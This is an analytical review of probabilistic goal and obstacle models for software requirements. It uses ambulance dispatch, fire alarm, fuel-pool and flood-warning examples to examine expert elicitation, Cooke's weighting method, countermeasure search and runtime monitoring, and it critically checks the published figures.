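A model of an existing system can at least be compared with that system's records. The paper-based system in the table reaches 30% and 84%, while the goal's specification in the same paper gives current values of 35% and 80%. Both pairs are only illustrations, so the mismatch doesn't mean the model failed a test. But with real records, a gap of four or five points would matter, because S1 and S2 are only two points apart at 14 minutes. Letier and van Lamsweerde had not yet validated their models against operational data.

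### From integrals to simulation

In 2004, Letier and van Lamsweerde calculated the rates with Mathematica, but expected this to become hard for complex equations. *Simulating and optimising design decisions in quantitative goal models* (Heaven and Letier, 2011) uses simulation instead. A computer draws a random value for each variable at the bottom of the model, applies the refinement equations and records the response time. It repeats this many times and counts how often the ambulance arrives within the limit. If the true rate is 95%, 10,000 repetitions will usually give a result within 0.4 percentage points of it. Simulation can also handle a shared part, such as the mine's water sensor, because the computer can use the same random value wherever the part appears.

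Heaven and Letier also searched for ambulance systems with high 8-minute and 14-minute rates and a low cost, according to Busari (2019) in *Modelling and Analysing Software Requirements and Architecture Decisions under Uncertainty*. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best designs found so far. It produces a shortlist of Pareto-optimal designs. A design is Pareto-optimal if no other design is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If S2 costs more than S1, and S1 costs more than paper, all three systems belong on the shortlist. Drawing up the list therefore requires no subjective weights, although somebody still has to choose from it.

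Busari points out that engineers had to program each of these simulations by hand, in a language such as R or MATLAB.

### When is it worth finding out more?

A simulation can include uncertainty about the inputs, but engineers may be able to reduce that uncertainty before they decide. In *Uncertainty, Risk, and Information Value in Software Requirements and Architecture*, Letier, Stefan and Barr (2014) added a way to estimate the value of reducing it, which they demonstrated on a system for coordinating emergency response teams.

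The two automated dispatch systems can illustrate the idea. Suppose planners care only about the 14-minute rate and think S2's failure probabilities are equally likely to be low or high. S2 would then reach either 95% or 90% of incidents in time, an average of 92.5%, so S1 with 93% is the better choice. If a trial could reveal the truth in advance, the planners would choose S2 in the good case and S1 in the bad one. Their expected rate would be

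0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 93% = 94%

The information is worth one percentage point, or ten more timely arrivals per 1,000 incidents. If the planners were already 95% sure of the low failure probabilities, they would choose S2 anyway, and the same information would be worth only 0.15 points. A real trial will leave some doubt, so it can't be worth more than the calculated value. To decide whether a trial is worth its cost, the planners also have to put a price on a timely arrival, and that price can be as subjective as a weight.

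### RADAR

Busari and Letier automated these steps in *RADAR*, the Requirements and Architecture Decision AnalyseR, which they presented in 2017. Engineers write the objectives, equations and available options in a small modelling language. The tool generates the possible designs, simulates them, shortlists the Pareto-optimal ones and estimates the value of further information.

The first version of RADAR tried every design. *Scalability Analysis of the RADAR Decision Support Tool* (2017) reports that the largest real example, the emergency response system with 6,912 designs, took 111 seconds. Each additional yes/no decision doubles the number of designs, so ten more decisions would raise the run time to about 32 hours if it grew in proportion to the number of designs. For larger problems, Busari later added search algorithms that examine only some of the designs.

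The models themselves are a bigger concern than speed. Busari rebuilt the London model in RADAR with five decisions: how to record incidents, allocate ambulances, contact crews and locate vehicles, and how many ambulances to have. These give 648 possible designs. The objectives are to maximise net financial benefit and minimise the risk of a response taking over 14 minutes. RADAR shortlisted five designs, all of which keep paper-based allocation, radio contact and the current 100 ambulances. Busari concludes that paper-based allocation outperforms automatic allocation in his model.

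His published equations don't support this conclusion. Automatic allocation takes five seconds on average instead of 60, and the faster data terminal takes 15 seconds, compared with 65 by radio. Neither costs anything in the model. The fastest way of recording incidents and the most accurate way of locating vehicles are also the cheapest. A single fully automated design should therefore beat all others on both objectives, leaving no trade-off.

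Random error may be part of the explanation. The net benefits of the five designs differ by less than £350 out of about £142,000. The assumed revenue has a standard deviation of about £30,000, so with 10,000 repetitions the random error in its average would be around £300. Busari may also have run equations that differ from the published ones.

The model leaves out any effect of the number of ambulances on the distance to the nearest one, so extra ambulances could never be worth their cost. In the 2004 formula they could. The equations also put the ambulance between 10,000 and 100,000 km from the incident. RADAR estimated the value of further information as close to zero, but the model's largest uncertainty by far is the revenue, which is the same for every design and so can't change the choice.

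The ambulance model is one example in an appendix, and other models had better sources. For the emergency response system, Busari and Letier took their inputs from a 2013 report by researchers who had studied the same system. But a tool that runs equations quickly will not detect that one is missing, and Busari writes that he checked his models only for plausibility. He leaves automated validation against observed data to future work.

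In *Towards Multi-objective Optimisation of Quantitative Goal Models* (2020), Ponsard and Darimont again treat the choice between alternative refinements as a tool-supported search for Pareto-optimal designs.

### Is the extra detail worth the effort?

Van Lamsweerde himself calls the 2004 method "more accurate but more heavyweight" than his later technique, which doesn't require distributions. In the later technique, engineers give each soft goal a gauge variable, a single estimated quantity that they add up over the subgoals. For example, his meeting scheduler has two interactions per participant, one email request plus one reply.

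For a deadline, this simplification can lead to the wrong choice. The ambulance service with an average of 11 minutes and a standard deviation of 2.24 meets the 14-minute limit in 91% of cases. A slower but steadier service, with an average of 12 minutes and a standard deviation of 1, meets it in 98%. The first service would score better on a gauge variable because its average is lower.

The obstacle method takes less work, although the two methods list a similar number of inputs. The 92.8% estimate for the ambulance service needed 12 numbers, and the 2004 comparison lists nine parameters for each system. But those nine are only some of the parameters in the model, and each one given as an average also needs a distribution around it. With measured quantities, engineers also have to write equations that suit the domain, whereas the obstacle method supplies a few general rules for combining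 probabilities. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde's method still needs an estimate for every leaf obstacle, but an engineer can estimate that 2% of ambulances get stuck in traffic without estimating how long the delays last.

How much that detail matters depends on the goal. If a pump has to start and a valve has to open, extra success at one can't make up for failure at the other, so a calculation with minutes or litres would add little. If several steps share a deadline or a budget, pass/fail subgoals can be far too pessimistic, as when they gave 47% instead of 91%. Letier and van Lamsweerde suggest starting with a simple model, using it to find the parts that could change an important decision, and modelling only those parts in more detail. An ambulance service could therefore use obstacles to find out why crews are late, and use distributions only for the few steps where crews can make up lost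 time.

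## Where do the probabilities come from, and how far can they be trusted?

The 92.8% estimate for the ambulance service depends on 12 numbers that Cailliau and van Lamsweerde assumed for the example. On a real project, engineers can find some of these numbers in logs, in manufacturers' specification sheets or in reliability databases, which list how often devices of a given type fail. For the rest, they have to ask domain experts, who can be wrong. In 2015, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde extended their method so that engineers can enter a range for each probability and get a range for the top goal.

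### A failure rate and doubt about the rate

Suppose a smoke detector is broken in 2.7% of fires. Even someone who knew this figure exactly couldn't tell whether the detector will work in the next fire. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde call this physical uncertainty. In practice, nobody knows the figure exactly, and the true rate might be 2% or 4%. They call this knowledge uncertainty.

The two kinds of uncertainty need different remedies. A more reliable detector reduces the physical uncertainty, although engineers may know less about its failure rate because it is new. More test records or more experts reduce the knowledge uncertainty, but the detector will fail just as often. A single figure of 2.7% doesn't show which remedy a project needs, because it could come from 10,000 recorded fires or from a guess.

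### Three estimates for each obstacle

Most firefighters and paramedics can't write down a probability distribution, so Cailliau and van Lamsweerde ask each expert for a low, a middle and a high estimate, and a computer fills in the rest of the distribution. For the broken smoke detector, one expert gives 2.4%, 2.7% and 3%. These are quantiles, meaning the expert sees a 10% chance that the true rate is below 2.4%, a 50% chance that it is below 2.7%, and a 10% chance that it is above 3%.

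In his thesis, Cailliau recommends choosing experts with different views and independent sources of knowledge, and training them to understand the model. He also advises engineers to keep each expert's original answers so that others can check them later.

### Testing the experts

Some experts are always too optimistic, and others give ranges that are far too narrow. To identify these experts, engineers add calibration questions, whose answers the engineers know but the experts don't. In the fire-alarm example, one question is how often a temperature sensor is broken. The answer is 4.4%. Expert 1's range of 2.3% to 2.8% misses it, while Expert 2's range of 4.1% to 5.2% includes it.

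Roger Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, turns such answers into a weight for each expert. It multiplies two scores:

- The calibration score is higher when the known answers fall inside and outside an expert's ranges about as often as they should. One answer in five should fall outside a range from the 10% to the 90% quantile.
- The information score is higher when the ranges are narrow.

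Expert 1 scores 0.9305 × 0.4216 = 0.392 and Expert 2 scores 1 × 0.4740 = 0.474. Dividing each score by their sum gives weights of 45% and 55%. Expert 1 gets nearly half the weight despite missing the temperature sensor, because one miss in a few questions is only weak evidence against an expert.

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde also offer a Bayesian method by Max Mendel and Thomas Sheridan. It starts from the assumption that every expert is unbiased, revises this assumption after each calibration question, and uses the revised version to interpret the experts' other estimates. In principle, it can correct the estimates of an expert who always guesses too low, while Cooke's method can only give that expert less weight. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde leave open which method is better.

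### When two experts disagree

Even when the experts' weights are fixed, the result depends on how their estimates are averaged. For the obstacle "battery out of service", Expert 1 estimates 2.3%, 2.5% and 2.8%, and Expert 2 estimates 0%, 0.1% and 0.2%. Cooke's method averages the two distributions, so the result has two peaks, with 45% of the probability around Expert 1's figures and 55% around Expert 2's.

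However, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde describe the combination as a weighted sum of the quantiles. Taken literally, this would give quantiles of 1.0%, 1.2% and 1.4%, a narrow range that neither expert thinks likely. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, warn that averaging quantiles tends to produce overconfidence. They report that in 18 of 33 studies, a statistical test at the 5% level rejected the resulting ranges as inaccurate.

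The choice of combination method determines whether the battery needs attention. The alarm's top goal is to evacuate the building within five minutes in at least 98% of fires, so a battery that fails in more than 2% of fires is enough on its own to miss the target. The chance that the battery fails this often is a little under one half if the experts' distributions are averaged, and almost zero if their quantiles are averaged. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde report that it is certain, which is consistent with using Expert 1's estimate alone. The Bayesian method might also have produced this result, but they don't say which method they used.

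If experts give only one number each, engineers can combine the numbers with an ordinary average or a geometric mean, but Cailliau points out that each has a flaw. Suppose one expert gives a generator a 10% chance of failing and the mains a 20% chance, and another expert gives the reverse. Both experts would conclude that the two fail together in 2% of cases. But averaging their estimates first gives 15% for each device, and 0.15 × 0.15 is 2.25%. A geometric mean avoids this error but gives a wrong result when either failure is enough to cut the power.

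### From the leaf obstacles to the top goal

Engineers use simulation to find the range for the top goal, as Heaven and Letier did for response times. The computer repeatedly draws a possible rate for each leaf obstacle and puts these rates into the Boolean formula for the goal's failure. For the fire alarm, the first few satisfaction rates might be 0.82, 0.84 and 0.848. The results form a distribution for the top goal.

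The procedure seems to draw each obstacle's rate separately, which assumes that the experts' errors are unrelated. Suppose they estimate ten obstacles at 1% each, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the sum of the ten rates has a standard deviation of about 0.95 points. If the experts are too optimistic about everything, the errors all go in the same direction and the standard deviation is 3 points. The distribution for the top goal may therefore be much too narrow, even though every leaf obstacle has a sensible range.

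### Violation uncertainty and uncertainty spread

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde summarise the distribution with two numbers. The violation uncertainty is the probability that the goal's satisfaction rate is below the required rate. If 300 of 1,000 simulated rates are too low, it is 0.3. The uncertainty spread measures how far below the required rate those 300 are:

US(G) = √[ (1/k) × Σ (required satisfaction rate − xᵢ)² ]

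Here x₁ to xₖ are the simulated rates below the required rate, and the sum is over all of them. For example, if a service's rate is equally likely to be 90% or 99% and the required rate is 95%, the violation uncertainty is 0.5 and the spread is 0.05.

For the fire alarm, the distribution runs from 80% to 90%, with a peak near 85%. All of it is below the required 98%, so the violation uncertainty is 1. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde give the spread as 0.1645 in one place and 0.1529 in another. Both seem slightly high, because 85% is only 13 points below the target. But with any of these figures, the alarm will miss its target by a wide margin if the experts' ranges are right.

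The two measures are more useful for comparing single obstacles. For each of the 13 leaf obstacles, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde repeat the calculation with all the others set to zero. Six of them can't break the target alone. These are the other seven:

| Leaf obstacle | Violation uncertainty | Uncertainty spread |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong smoke notification | 1 | 0.0196 |
| Smoke detector broken | 1 | 0.0076 |
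| Battery out of service | 1 | 0.0058 |
| Fire detection delayed | 0.69 | 0.0091 |
| Notification to the central unit delayed | 0.67 | 0.0090 |
| Network down | 0.62 | 0.0119 |
| Smoke noticed too late | 0.16 | 0.0003 |

A broken smoke detector is certain to push the rate below the required 98%, but by less than one percentage point. If the required rate were 97%, this obstacle alone would almost never cause a miss. With the 98% target, a network failure is less likely than a broken detector to cause a miss, but the shortfall would be larger.

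The name "uncertainty spread" is misleading, because the number combines uncertainty about the rate with the rate's distance from the target. If engineers knew for certain that the alarm worked in 85% of fires, the spread would still be 0.13. The spread can also rise when a design improves. In Cailliau's example of a pool for spent nuclear fuel, adding repairs to the cooling system lowers the violation uncertainty from 0.90 to 0.03 but raises the spread from 0.17 to 0.38, because the few simulated rates that still miss the target are far from it. Engineers therefore have to read the two measures together.

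### The Brussels ambulance study

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde tried the method on the ambulance dispatching system in Brussels, where Cailliau was a volunteer paramedic. Their model had 71 goals and 76 obstacles, 47 of them leaf obstacles. The top goal was to resolve at least 95% of incidents. The service recorded only some of the failure rates and did not publish them, so the researchers asked five experienced paramedics for estimates.

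Cailliau and van Lamsweerde say that stakeholders gave them real data, which they replaced in the published study with "fictitious but realistic" data for confidentiality. The study therefore shows how the method works on a large model, but its numbers are not findings about ambulances in Brussels.

The paramedics gave a lowest, a most likely and a highest value for each obstacle. People usually make such ranges too narrow, so the researchers treated the lowest and highest values as the 10% and 90% quantiles and widened the range further. They used the most likely value as the median, although the two can differ. One paramedic, for example, gave 10% as both the lowest and the most likely value for how often a crew's shift ends before the crew reaches the incident.

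One of the three calibration questions was how often an allocated ambulance is away from its station. The known answer was 50%. The paramedics' most likely values were 30%, 40%, 15%, 40% and 4%, all too low, and two of their five ranges ended at 25% or below.

For the top goal, the violation uncertainty was 1 and the spread was 0.9189, which puts the typical satisfaction rate at around 3%. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde explain that the model contains no countermeasures, so it predicts how often a mission goes perfectly. They add that the result roughly agrees with experience, but they give no measured rate. Rough agreement is a weak test here. If each of 47 independent obstacles could defeat the goal alone, average probabilities of 5% and 10% would give satisfaction rates of about 9% and 0.7%, and someone who knows that perfect missions are rare might find either rate plausible.

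Four obstacles each broke the 95% target with more than 90% certainty:

- somebody cancels the mobilisation;
- the crew has turned off the mobile data terminal;
- the ambulance is in a radio or GPS blackspot;
- the hospital has not assigned an available bed.

The first two were also calibration questions, with known rates of 13% and 33.3%. Both rates are well above 5%, so the researchers could have identified these two without asking anyone. Only the other two came from the paramedics' estimates.

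With the first paramedic's estimates alone, 30 leaf obstacles would have looked potentially critical and the spread would have been 0.9471. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde conclude that using more experts reduced the uncertainty. But the spread fell mostly because the other four were more optimistic, which raised the typical rate from about 0.3% to 3%. The researchers also suggest asking more experts about the 18 obstacles with a spread above 0.10, or breaking these obstacles down further, but this may be wasted effort for some of them. If a data terminal were off in exactly 33.3% of cases and this always defeated the goal, the spread would be 0.28, and further questions couldn't reduce it.

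### How much depends on whom you ask

Cailliau's thesis contains a later version of the study with 56 goals and 84 obstacles, 54 of them leaf obstacles. In it, seven obstacles broke the target with more than 90% certainty, and only one of them, the blackspot, was among the four found earlier. When Cailliau used his own estimates instead, 17 obstacles were critical on their own, but these included only three of the seven. One reason is that he had estimated only 34 of the 54 leaf obstacles.

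The paramedics disagreed most about the data terminal. One thought crews turned it off in 53% to 80% of cases, and the other four said 0% or 1%. None of the five ranges included the known answer, 33.3%. An ordinary average of their most likely values gives 13.5%. A geometric mean gives zero, because it multiplies the values together and at least one of them is zero.

The known answers can be doubtful. In different parts of his thesis, Cailliau puts the share of allocated ambulances away from their station at 5% (a typical figure), 33% (his own estimate) and 50% (the calibration answer). The wording may have meant something different each time. If so, an expert who understood the question differently could be given less weight despite answering it correctly as they read it.

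### Does weighting the experts work?

Researchers have tested Cooke's method far more thoroughly than its use in goal models. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate, meaning that the known answers fell within their ranges about as often as they should. This is a good reason to test experts before relying on them, but it doesn't prove that weighting them helps.

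In the 2017 paper, Colson and Cooke compared weighted experts with equally weighted ones on the same 33 studies. The weighted combination scored better in all but one study when they tested it on the questions used to set the weights. This is an easy test, because the weights already favour the experts who did well on those questions. For a harder test, they set the weights with about 80% of the calibration questions and scored the result on the rest. Weighting then did better in 26 studies, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times if the two methods were equally good.

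But the score on which weighting won multiplies accuracy by information. On the held-back questions, the weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but scored only about 75% as high on accuracy. Weighting therefore won because it gave narrower ranges, even though it was less accurate. This may make it a poor choice for an engineer who has to show that a system meets a minimum rate, because a range that is too narrow can hide a violation.

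Other researchers have disputed the advantage of weighting. Robert Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance. Lin and Cheng used the same technique and found a significant advantage across a set of 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the set to 40.

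Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against weighting. In his example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both deserve the same weight. If an analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast gives the removed toss only a 32% chance of being tails. Removing one of the heads has the opposite effect, so the weighted forecast always favors the wrong outcome. The objection is sound, but the example also shows how much a single question can change the weights.

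Eggstaff and colleagues avoided this problem by testing nearly every way of dividing the questions in 62 studies, and weighting did significantly better than equal weights. Colson and Cooke used a corrected version of the Eggstaff program. Overall, the evidence favours weighting, although Cooke invented the method and co-wrote its main defence. Weighting also did worse in some studies. In one named San Diego, equal weights did better however many questions Colson and Cooke used to set the weights.

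The Brussels study used only three calibration questions, too few to separate good experts from bad ones. The 33 studies used between seven and 17, and *Progress with Out of Sample Validation* (Cooke and Colson, 2015) gives about ten as the usual number. Suppose a good expert's ranges contain the true value 80% of the time and an overconfident expert's ranges contain it only half the time. If the pass mark is two out of three, the good expert passes 90% of the time and the overconfident one 50%. With ten questions and a pass mark of seven, the good expert still passes 88% of the time, but the overconfident one passes only 17%.

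Adding calibration questions takes more work, and Hanea and Nane already describe the method as fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. A project with only three calibration questions can at least repeat the calculation with equal weights for all experts. If the same obstacles remain critical, the choice of weights hardly matters.

### Obstacles that nobody listed

Better experts can't correct for an obstacle that is missing from the model. Cailliau defines an obstacle refinement as complete when the larger obstacle has zero probability if none of the listed smaller ones occurs. The calculation therefore assigns zero probability to anything the engineers overlooked, with no uncertainty range.

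Suppose that crews in the ambulance example go to the wrong address in 3% of calls and nobody has listed this as an obstacle. The true rate for the top goal would then be about 90.0% instead of 92.8%. Even if the experts were right about every listed obstacle and the calculated range were very narrow, it would still be around 92.8%, which is too high.

Leaving out obstacles usually makes a design look better than it is, because adding an obstacle can't raise the computed satisfaction rate. It also tends to favour new designs, because people have watched an old system fail for years and can list its obstacles, while many of a new system's obstacles have yet to occur. A model can still be too pessimistic overall if it also leaves out how people recover from failures.

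Listing an obstacle doesn't help if everybody estimates its probability at zero. In the later Brussels study, all five paramedics estimated a 0% probability that a crew would take a mobilisation order meant for another ambulance. Van Lamsweerde and Letier had linked the same obstacle to many of the failures in London. It may not have occurred in Brussels, but Cailliau advises evaluating it further before removing it from the model.

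At IBA, a company that makes proton-therapy equipment, Cailliau's goal and obstacle models revealed risks that professional risk analysts had missed in an earlier analysis. This is evidence that the method finds more obstacles, but we can't tell from it how many are still missing.

Where records exist, engineers can add a leaf obstacle called "other causes". If 9% of ambulances arrive late and the listed obstacles explain only 7%, the remaining two percentage points belong there. Engineers won't know what to fix, but the estimate will be more accurate. For a new system, they can run a trial and count the failures that no listed obstacle explains. If there are none in 300 calls, they can be about 95% confident that unlisted obstacles cause fewer than 1% of calls to fail, provided the trial resembles normal use. A trial held only in June, for example, would miss failures caused by snow.

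## How do the estimates guide countermeasures, and has this worked?

An ambulance service with an estimated rate of 92.8% can see that it will miss its 95% standard, but it still has to decide what to change. In his thesis, Cailliau turns this decision into a search. Engineers list possible countermeasures, recalculate the top goal's rate for every combination of them, and choose the cheapest combination that reaches the required rate. A running system can repeat the search using obstacle rates from its own records. The calculations work on models of realistic size, but there is very little evidence that the predicted rates match the actual ones.

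### The cheapest combination that is good enough

Suppose the ambulance service is considering five countermeasures. The table uses invented costs and assumes that each countermeasure removes its obstacle completely.

| Countermeasure | Obstacle it removes | Frequency of obstacle | Cost | Top goal's rate with this countermeasure alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teach crews every district | Unfamiliar area | 20% | 6 | 94.55% |
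| Second GPS device | No working GPS | 10% | 2 | 94.55% |
| Second fax machine | Fax fails | 10% | 1 | 93.05% |
| Live traffic routing | Traffic jam | 2% | 3 | 94.62% |
| More frequent maintenance | Breakdown | 0.5% | 2 | 93.23% |

None of these reaches 95% alone. The cheapest combination that does is the second GPS and more frequent maintenance, which costs 4 and gives a rate of 95.02%.

This pair leaves out the fix for the most frequent obstacle, which is that one mobilised ambulance in five goes to an area its crew doesn't know. In the model, the crew gets lost only if the GPS is also broken, so a second GPS helps as much as teaching crews every district, at a third of the cost. The fax fails in 10% of cases, but a second machine adds only 0.3 percentage points because the phone is already a backup. Maintenance addresses the rarest obstacle in the table, but it is worth buying because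 the service needs less than half a percentage point more once it has the second GPS.

Cailliau finds such combinations in two steps:

1. Find the lowest total cost at which some combination reaches the required rate.
2. Among the combinations with that cost, choose the one with the highest rate.

If no combination reaches the required rate, engineers take the one that comes closest.

The first step can exclude a much better option. Combining the second GPS with live traffic routing instead of maintenance costs 5 rather than 4 and raises the rate to 96.44%, or 14 more timely arrivals per 1,000 incidents. The procedure never presents this pair, whereas a list of Pareto-optimal designs, such as RADAR produces, would include both pairs. The cheaper pair also has almost no margin. If the second GPS is broken as often as the first, the cheaper pair's rate drops to 94.84% and the service misses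 its standard again, while the pair with traffic routing would still reach 96.26%.

### How a countermeasure changes the model

Cailliau considers a countermeasure valid if it makes the obstacle less likely, or if it makes the blocked goal or a goal above it more likely to succeed when the obstacle occurs. He attaches it to the lowest goal it can rescue, so that engineers change as little of the model as possible. The countermeasure can either replace the blocked goal or serve as an exception to it.

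His example is again the pool for spent nuclear fuel, which needs extra water when its cooling fails. The computed rate for this goal is 81.74%. If software rather than an operator requests the water, a new goal replaces the old one and the rate rises to only 81.77%. If a spare pump starts whenever the main pump fails, the original goal stays in the model with an exception for pump failure, and the rate rises to 94.94%.

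That last figure assumes that the spare pump always works. Cailliau suggests a quick test of whether a countermeasure's own obstacles are worth another round of analysis. Engineers calculate the top goal's rate twice, first assuming the countermeasure never works, then assuming it always does. For the spare pump the difference is 13.2 points, so its obstacles are worth studying. If the pump worked nine times out of ten, the top goal's rate would be about 93.6%.

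Cailliau's full search covers the 64 possible combinations of six countermeasures, and 24 of them reach the required rate of 95%. The smallest of these contain two countermeasures, and the best pair, repairing the cooling system and adding a backup power supply, gives 97.18%. The spare pump alone misses the target by 0.06 percentage points, a difference far too small to justify from expert estimates. Cailliau gave every countermeasure a cost of 1, so the search only minimised the number of countermeasures.

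When the estimates have ranges, he relaxes the test and accepts a combination if the probability of missing the required rate is below a chosen limit. With a limit of 5%, repairing the cooling system is enough for the pool.

The search ignores some interactions between countermeasures that matter in practice. Two countermeasures may share a component, so adding their costs counts that component twice, or they may conflict. Cailliau excludes conflicting combinations in principle but leaves the handling of these interactions to future work.

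Weakening a goal also counts as a countermeasure. If the ambulance service changed its limit from 14 minutes to 20, its computed rate would rise even though ambulances arrived no sooner. This change would cost almost nothing, so a search based only on rates and costs would tend to select it over real improvements. Cailliau requires domain experts to approve weakened goals, and the method depends heavily on these experts rejecting unsuitable ones.

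### Two other ways of choosing

Martin Feather, Steven Cornford and others developed Defect Detection and Prevention (DDP) at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for decisions early in a project. According to Cailliau's account, experts meet in workshops and agree on five kinds of numbers:

- the weight of each requirement;
- the likelihood of each failure mode, and the cost of repairing it;
- the share of each requirement that would be lost if the failure mode occurred;
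- the effect of each countermeasure on each failure mode;
- the cost of each countermeasure.

DDP multiplies the effects of countermeasures, so two that reduce the same failure mode by 50% and 40% leave 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of it. It adds up the losses from different failure modes and caps the total at 1 for each requirement. This cap can make a useful countermeasure look worthless. Suppose two failure modes are certain to occur and each destroys 90% of a requirement, a total of 1.8. A countermeasure that halves one of them lowers the total to 1.35, but the capped loss is still 1. Cailliau therefore thinks showing the full sum would be better.

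Either the experts choose countermeasures using charts, or software searches for the best set within a budget. The software search reverses Cailliau's problem, which is to minimize cost while meeting a fixed required rate. With a budget of 5, the ambulance service would choose the second GPS and traffic routing.

Cailliau objects that such numbers have little physical meaning. Letier and van Lamsweerde made the same objection to weighted scores. DDP's requirement trees also only group related items, so experts have to estimate every loss directly, whereas in a goal model engineers can calculate how a broken GPS affects the top goal. But DDP's weights let engineers treat a minor loss differently from a disaster, which they can't do with a single satisfaction rate. NASA used DDP internally for many years, so engineers there presumably found it helpful. Cailliau's review cites no comparison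 between the losses DDP predicted and those that occurred.

The third approach needs no numbers at first. *Risk Modelling and Reasoning in Goal Models* (Asnar, Giorgini and Mylopoulos, 2006) adds events and treatments to Tropos, a method for modelling the goals of the people and organisations around a system. Every goal, event and treatment carries the two-sided evidence labels from Giorgini and Mylopoulos's earlier scheme. An event's likelihood depends on these labels, and its severity on the type of link to a goal, from strongly positive to strongly negative.

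Their example is a vehicle manufacturer that wants to cut costs. It could reduce its workforce, lower salaries or use raw materials better. Lowering salaries looks cheap, but a strike could prevent it and slow production. The company could help set up a labour association, which would make a strike less likely but give workers more bargaining power, making it harder to lower salaries. The model can include this side effect because it can link treatments to goals as well as to events. An event can also be a risk for one goal and an opportunity for another. For instance, a new competitor may lure away skilled workers but also motivate those who stay.

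The analysis starts with an algorithm that works backwards from the top goals to find sets of leaf goals that would satisfy them. The analyst picks a few of these sets, for example the cheapest, checks each against the events, and adds treatments wherever the risk is too high. Asnar and colleagues thus consider alternative designs together with their risks, while Cailliau's search starts from a single design.

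However, the analyst makes the shortlist before knowing what the treatments will cost. In the example, the company drops the raw-materials option as too expensive and keeps the salary cut. If preventing a strike is costly, the option it dropped might have been cheaper overall. The labels also give no predicted rate to compare with a measured one. In this version, treatments can make an event less likely but can't reduce its impact. Cailliau notes that the group later added treatments that reduce impact, as well as quantitative reasoning.

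### Switching countermeasures while the system runs

Estimates made during design may be wrong from the start or become wrong later. Cailliau therefore extends his method so that a running system can measure its obstacles and change its own countermeasures. Engineers still have to identify and specify the countermeasures in advance. The system then repeats this cycle:

1. Count how often each leaf obstacle occurs.
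2. Use these rates to recalculate the rates of the high-level goals.
3. If a goal falls below its required rate, search for a better set of countermeasures.
4. Turn the new countermeasures on and the old ones off.

The counting relies on monitors, small programs that check a sequence of observations against the definition of an obstacle. The system starts a new copy of each monitor, usually once a second, to check whether the obstacle occurs from that moment on. The copy ends with "true" or "false", or remains undecided until it has more observations. For each state of the system, the share of decided copies that ended with "true" is an estimate of the state probability. The obstacle's rate is the highest of these estimates, as in the 2018 definition.

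In one example, a flood-warning system has an obstacle that occurs when the air is dusty for three observations in a row. The system passes through the states A, B, B, C, C, A, A and C, where A and B are dusty and C is clear. Only the copy that started at the first observation ends with "true". Two other copies started in state A and both fail, so the rate for A is one in three. No copy succeeds from B or C, so one in three is also the rate of the obstacle. (Cailliau gives one in two, because he counts the last copy from A as undecided although the air has already cleared.)

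Such a small sample is obviously unreliable. Cailliau uses a standard formula to find how many observations the system needs:

n = (1.96 ÷ margin)² × p × (1 − p)

Estimating an obstacle rate p of about 20% to within one percentage point with 95% confidence requires about 6,150 observations, which take an hour and 42 minutes at one per second. All of them have to come from the state that determines the rate, so collecting them may take much longer. The formula also assumes that the observations are independent. Air that is dusty now will usually still be dusty a second later, so thousands of observations from one windy morning contain much less information than the same number of independent ones.

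Waiting for more data makes sudden changes harder to detect, because they hardly affect an average taken over many hours of observation. Cailliau therefore suggests keeping only recent results, such as the last 100. But with 100 independent observations, the margin of error for the same obstacle is almost eight points, so a system that reacts quickly will sometimes respond to random variation.

The result also depends on which states the system can distinguish. Suppose dust is a problem 30% of the time when the river is high and 2% when it is low, and the river is high 10% of the time. A monitor that doesn't record the water level will report an average of 4.8%. The warning system would then look reliable even though its sensor often fails when a flood is most likely. Cailliau acknowledges that a coarse division into states can underestimate an obstacle's probability in this way.

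### The flood and ambulance simulations

Cailliau first tried the method on a simulated flood-warning system that can measure a river's speed by ultrasound or camera. At 08:26 the ultrasound sensor began to fail more often, the rate for warning residents fell below its required level, and the system switched to the camera. At 09:21 the camera images became too noisy, and the system switched back to ultrasound. A false reading at 08:47 caused no change because it lasted only two seconds and the system looked for better countermeasures only every five minutes.

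His larger test simulated ambulance dispatching in Brussels, with 15 ambulances and about 100 incidents over four hours. The real service has about 25 ambulances and 300 incidents a day. The software used 109 monitors and checked 351 conditions every second. Updating the monitors took less than 50 milliseconds, but searching for new countermeasures took about two minutes.

There were three scenarios:

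- During rush hour, more ambulances got stuck in traffic. The software began to give their incidents to other ambulances, and it also relaxed a goal to allow more time for the trip to hospital.
- In the morning, the required rate for not sending crews straight from one mission to the next rose from 50% to 80%. The software began to allocate ambulances that were waiting at their stations.
- Late at night, crews forgot to press their status buttons. The software began to detect departures and arrivals automatically.

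In each scenario the computed rate rose back above its required level. This is good evidence that the monitors, the goal model and the dispatching software can work together. The simulation also exposed mistakes in the specifications, including missing conditions and unrealistic time limits.

The simulation results are weaker evidence that the ambulances did better. The software calculates the rates of the high-level goals from the rates of the obstacles. When it adopts a countermeasure, it also changes the model so that the old obstacle no longer counts against the goal, so some of the recovery may come from the new model. In the rush-hour scenario, one of the two countermeasures changed only the time limit. Every ambulance's arrival time was available in the simulator, so Cailliau could have counted timely arrivals before and after each change, but he reports only the computed rates. With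 100 incidents, such a count would have had a margin of error of about four percentage points around a rate of 95%, but a longer simulation would have narrowed it.

### Proofs and running times

Cailliau evaluates his methods for correctness, speed, applicability, usefulness and ease of use. For correctness, he offers a proof that the real system will do at least as well as the computed rate. The proof holds only if the model is complete and engineers have applied the right rule at every step. It doesn't account for shared causes, such as a telephone line that serves both the fax and the phone, so it can't replace checking predictions against records.

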